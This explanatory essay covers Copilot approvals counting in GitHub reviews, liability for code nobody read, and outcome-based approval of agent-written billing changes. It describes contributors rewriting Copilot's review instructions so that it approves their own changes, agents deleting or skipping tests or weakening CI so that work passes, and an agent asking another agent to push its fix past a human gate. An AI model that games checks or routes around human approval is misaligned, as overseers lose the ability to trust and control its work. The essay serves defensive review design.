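On 1 September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators can let Copilot's approval count the same way as a colleague's. The feature is in public preview and off by default. Every Copilot review now includes an opinion on whether the change is ready, but that opinion counts only if an administrator has turned on approvals and Copilot submits an approval. If someone edits the change after Copilot approves it, GitHub cancels the approval.

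Administrators can also limit Copilot's approvals to certain files. GitHub's *Required reviewer rule is now generally available* (2026) describes a separate setting that requires named teams to approve changes to particular files. For example, two members of the security team might have to approve any change to the login code. The online shop could use both settings to accept Copilot's approval for help pages but require the billing team to approve changes to payment code.

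Copilot's approval does not guarantee that a code change is free of issues. Help Net Security's *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change* (2026) reports GitHub's own estimates that its most thorough review catches 67% of issues, at a median cost of $7.90, and its cheapest catches 57%, at $0.19.

An administrator should examine two cases before turning on Copilot approvals. The first is changes that Copilot itself writes. If a developer asks Copilot for a change, GitHub doesn't count that developer's approval, so a second person has to review it. If Copilot's approval counted here, one person could request a change and merge it without involving anyone else.

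The second concerns the reviewer's instructions. Copilot reads a team's review instructions from the branch that contains the proposed edits, according to GitHub's documentation. A contributor could therefore rewrite the instructions as part of a change, and Copilot would follow the new version when reviewing that change. This is convenient for testing new instructions when Copilot only comments. Once its approval counts, a person should have to approve any change to the instruction files, for the same reason that Anthropic's `/ship` command does not commit edits to such files.

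Since August, GitHub has also let administrators require an extra human approval for changes that Copilot makes in response to a Microsoft Teams chat, according to Digital Magazin's *GitHub*. Anyone in the chat can help plan the work, but only people with permission to edit the codebase can have Copilot make changes.

### Who is liable when nobody has read the code

Platform settings determine who can merge a change, but not who is liable if it causes harm. In its February 2026 analysis of StrongDM's software factory, Stanford Law School argues that existing legal frameworks are based on the assumption that someone looked at the work. It asks who would be liable if an access-control product failed because of an error no person had seen: the engineers who designed the factory, the company that supplied the model, or the company that sold the product.

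The analysis also describes gaps in standards and contracts. A seller can truthfully tell a customer that agents wrote the software and other agents tested it, but no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score, and no audit method covers tests against imitation services. Sellers still use "as is" clauses and liability limits from a time when people wrote and reviewed every line. The analysis suggests that a confident seller could offer a warranty based on its test results, but insurers have no category for such a product, and investors might see the warranty as an unnecessary risk.

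Who is liable is clearer than this suggests, at least when software injures someone. Under strict product liability, an injured person must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone was careless, so liability doesn't depend on whether anyone reviewed the code. Courts in the United States have disagreed about whether software counts as a product. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product if it is placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

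Under the directive, the manufacturer is liable for the defect. In StrongDM's case, that would be the company, not its three engineers. The model supplier's liability is less clear. The directive can make the maker of a defective component liable, but a coding agent that wrote the program but isn't part of the finished product may not count as a component.

The directive also narrows the other two gaps. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence and, if the manufacturer refuses, presume that the product was defective. The manufacturer can't use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, or escape liability just because nobody had read the code. It has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect, but this depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, not on what the company knew.

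But the directive covers only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of data, but not for property or data they use only for work. A business whose secrets leak through faulty access software would mostly have to rely on its contract, where the old disclaimers still matter. Customers whom the shop charged twice would use ordinary contract and consumer law to get their money back, and wouldn't need to know who had reviewed the code.

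Human review could matter more in a negligence case, where a court asks whether the company took reasonable care. If competitors have a person review payment code and the company doesn't, a claimant could use that against it. But a record showing that someone approved 300 changes in a day could also hurt its defence.

### Approving code and approving an outcome

Someone who approves an *outcome* judges what the change is for, what happened when the team ran it, what new access it receives, and how the team will release and undo it, rather than the edited lines they would judge when approving a diff.

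Clause 6.5.1 of the payment-card standard already requires something close to outcome approval. Each change needs approval, a reason, a record of its effect on security, tests, and a procedure for returning to a secure state after a failure. The clause does not require the approver to read the code. In their survey, Rahman and colleagues similarly distinguish a correct change from one that comes with enough information to judge it.

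Outcome approval makes better use of what people know, since the shop's marketing manager can answer the question about discount codes without reading any code. It also takes less time when an agent writes 2,000 lines of code to do something simple.

Like a test, an outcome approval covers only the situations someone tried. Code that unlocks every account on a certain date behaves normally until then, and a program can take payments correctly while writing card numbers to a log. The guidance for clause 6.2.3 recommends that code reviews look for hidden features and for sensitive data in logs. A scanner, an AI reviewer or a person therefore also has to inspect the code.

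The approver also needs evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's summary. If the agent misinterpreted the request, its summary will probably contain the same error. The test results and the list of new permissions should come directly from CI and the hosting platform.

### What the approver of a billing change needs to see

Suppose the shop's card processor sometimes takes too long to reply, and the shop cancels the order. An agent writes a change that retries the charge. If the first charge went through and only the reply was lost, the retry can charge the customer twice. The usual protection is to send the same unique reference with both attempts, so that the processor recognises the second as a repeat. That protection fails if the agent's code creates a new reference for each attempt, and the mistake may be a single misplaced line.

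| What the approver checks | Good evidence | Reason to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The head of billing confirms the rule: retry once, and never charge an order twice | A vague aim, such as "make payments more reliable" |
| Behaviour | In a test where the processor takes the money but its reply is lost, the customer pays once | The tests cover only payments that the processor refuses |
| Changes to the tests | A list of every test the agent edited, removed or skipped, with reasons | The agent removed an older test for duplicate charges |
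| Permissions | The code gets no new access | The code gets a key that can also issue refunds |
| Release | 1% of orders at first, an alert for duplicate charges, and a named engineer watching | Every customer gets the change at once |
| Rollback | A flag that stops retries, and a way to find and refund duplicate charges | The plan restores the old code but refunds nobody |

GitHub's advice supports the rows about tests and permissions. @IT's *AIが書いたコード「問題なさそう」こそ本当は危ない GitHubが警告する“地雷”の正体* (2026) summarises a guide that GitHub published in May for people who review agent-written changes. According to the guide, reviewers should check whether the agent deleted or skipped tests, lowered the required coverage, or altered a CI step so that it can no longer fail. For a bug fix, they should ask for a test that fails on the old code and passes on the new. The guide also recommends giving automated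 tasks that use AI as few permissions as possible. It describes Copilot's review as a filter to use before human review, not a replacement for it. Four months after publishing the guide, GitHub let Copilot's approval count.

The approver should also check that the first stage of the release will last long enough to reveal a fault. Suppose the shop takes 6,000 orders an hour, the processor responds late to 0.5% of them, and in a third of those cases it has already taken the money. A faulty retry would double-charge ten customers an hour if it ran on every order. If the first stage covers only 1% of orders, it would produce one duplicate every ten hours on average. The chance of seeing no duplicates would be 9% after one day and under 1% after two, so two days is a reasonable minimum.

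With this evidence, the head of billing could approve the outcome without reading the whole change. An engineer who knows the card processor should still read the lines that create the reference, because there are few of them and a mistake there would cost customers money. A security review under clause 6.2.3 might not catch the mistake, because the clause is about vulnerabilities that attackers could use, and a customer can be charged twice without any attack.

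### Does a signature without understanding add safety?

Many approvers will have neither this evidence nor the time to study it. One view is that their signatures still add some safety, because they stop anyone from acting alone. Someone who steals one developer's account can't merge a change if a second person must approve it. The payment-card guidance similarly justifies management approval on the grounds that it makes the review process harder to bypass. At Anthropic, a human gate stopped the incident-response agent that had asked another agent to push its fix. Approvers who know they will have to explain a failure also have a reason to ask questions, and a manager who can't read code can still refuse a release that has no rollback plan.

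Critics argue that such a signature only determines who gets blamed. An approver who can't tell a good change from a bad one won't catch the faulty payment reference, even if they have to sign for it. The signature may even do harm if the author takes less care because someone else will approve the change. It also doesn't protect the company from injured customers' claims, since under strict liability they can claim against the manufacturer regardless of who signed.

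The first view is right about unauthorised changes and the second about honest mistakes. But requiring approval protects against unauthorised changes only if the approver sometimes refuses. If a colleague approves every request within seconds, someone with a stolen account can get a change through just by requesting approval.

A company could test whether its approvers catch problems, much as Anthropic's security team already tries to sneak malicious changes past its AI reviewers. It could submit 40 requests with known problems, such as an unexplained permission or a missing rollback plan, and block them from merging even if they are approved. If the approvers refused only two, their sign-off would be close to a formality. One possible remedy comes from the payment-card guidance, which describes code review as tiring and recommends that companies monitor reviewers' workloads and give them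 small amounts of code from applications they know.

The shop's records should also show what each person approved. Someone who authorised a release without reading the code shouldn't have to sign a statement that they read it.
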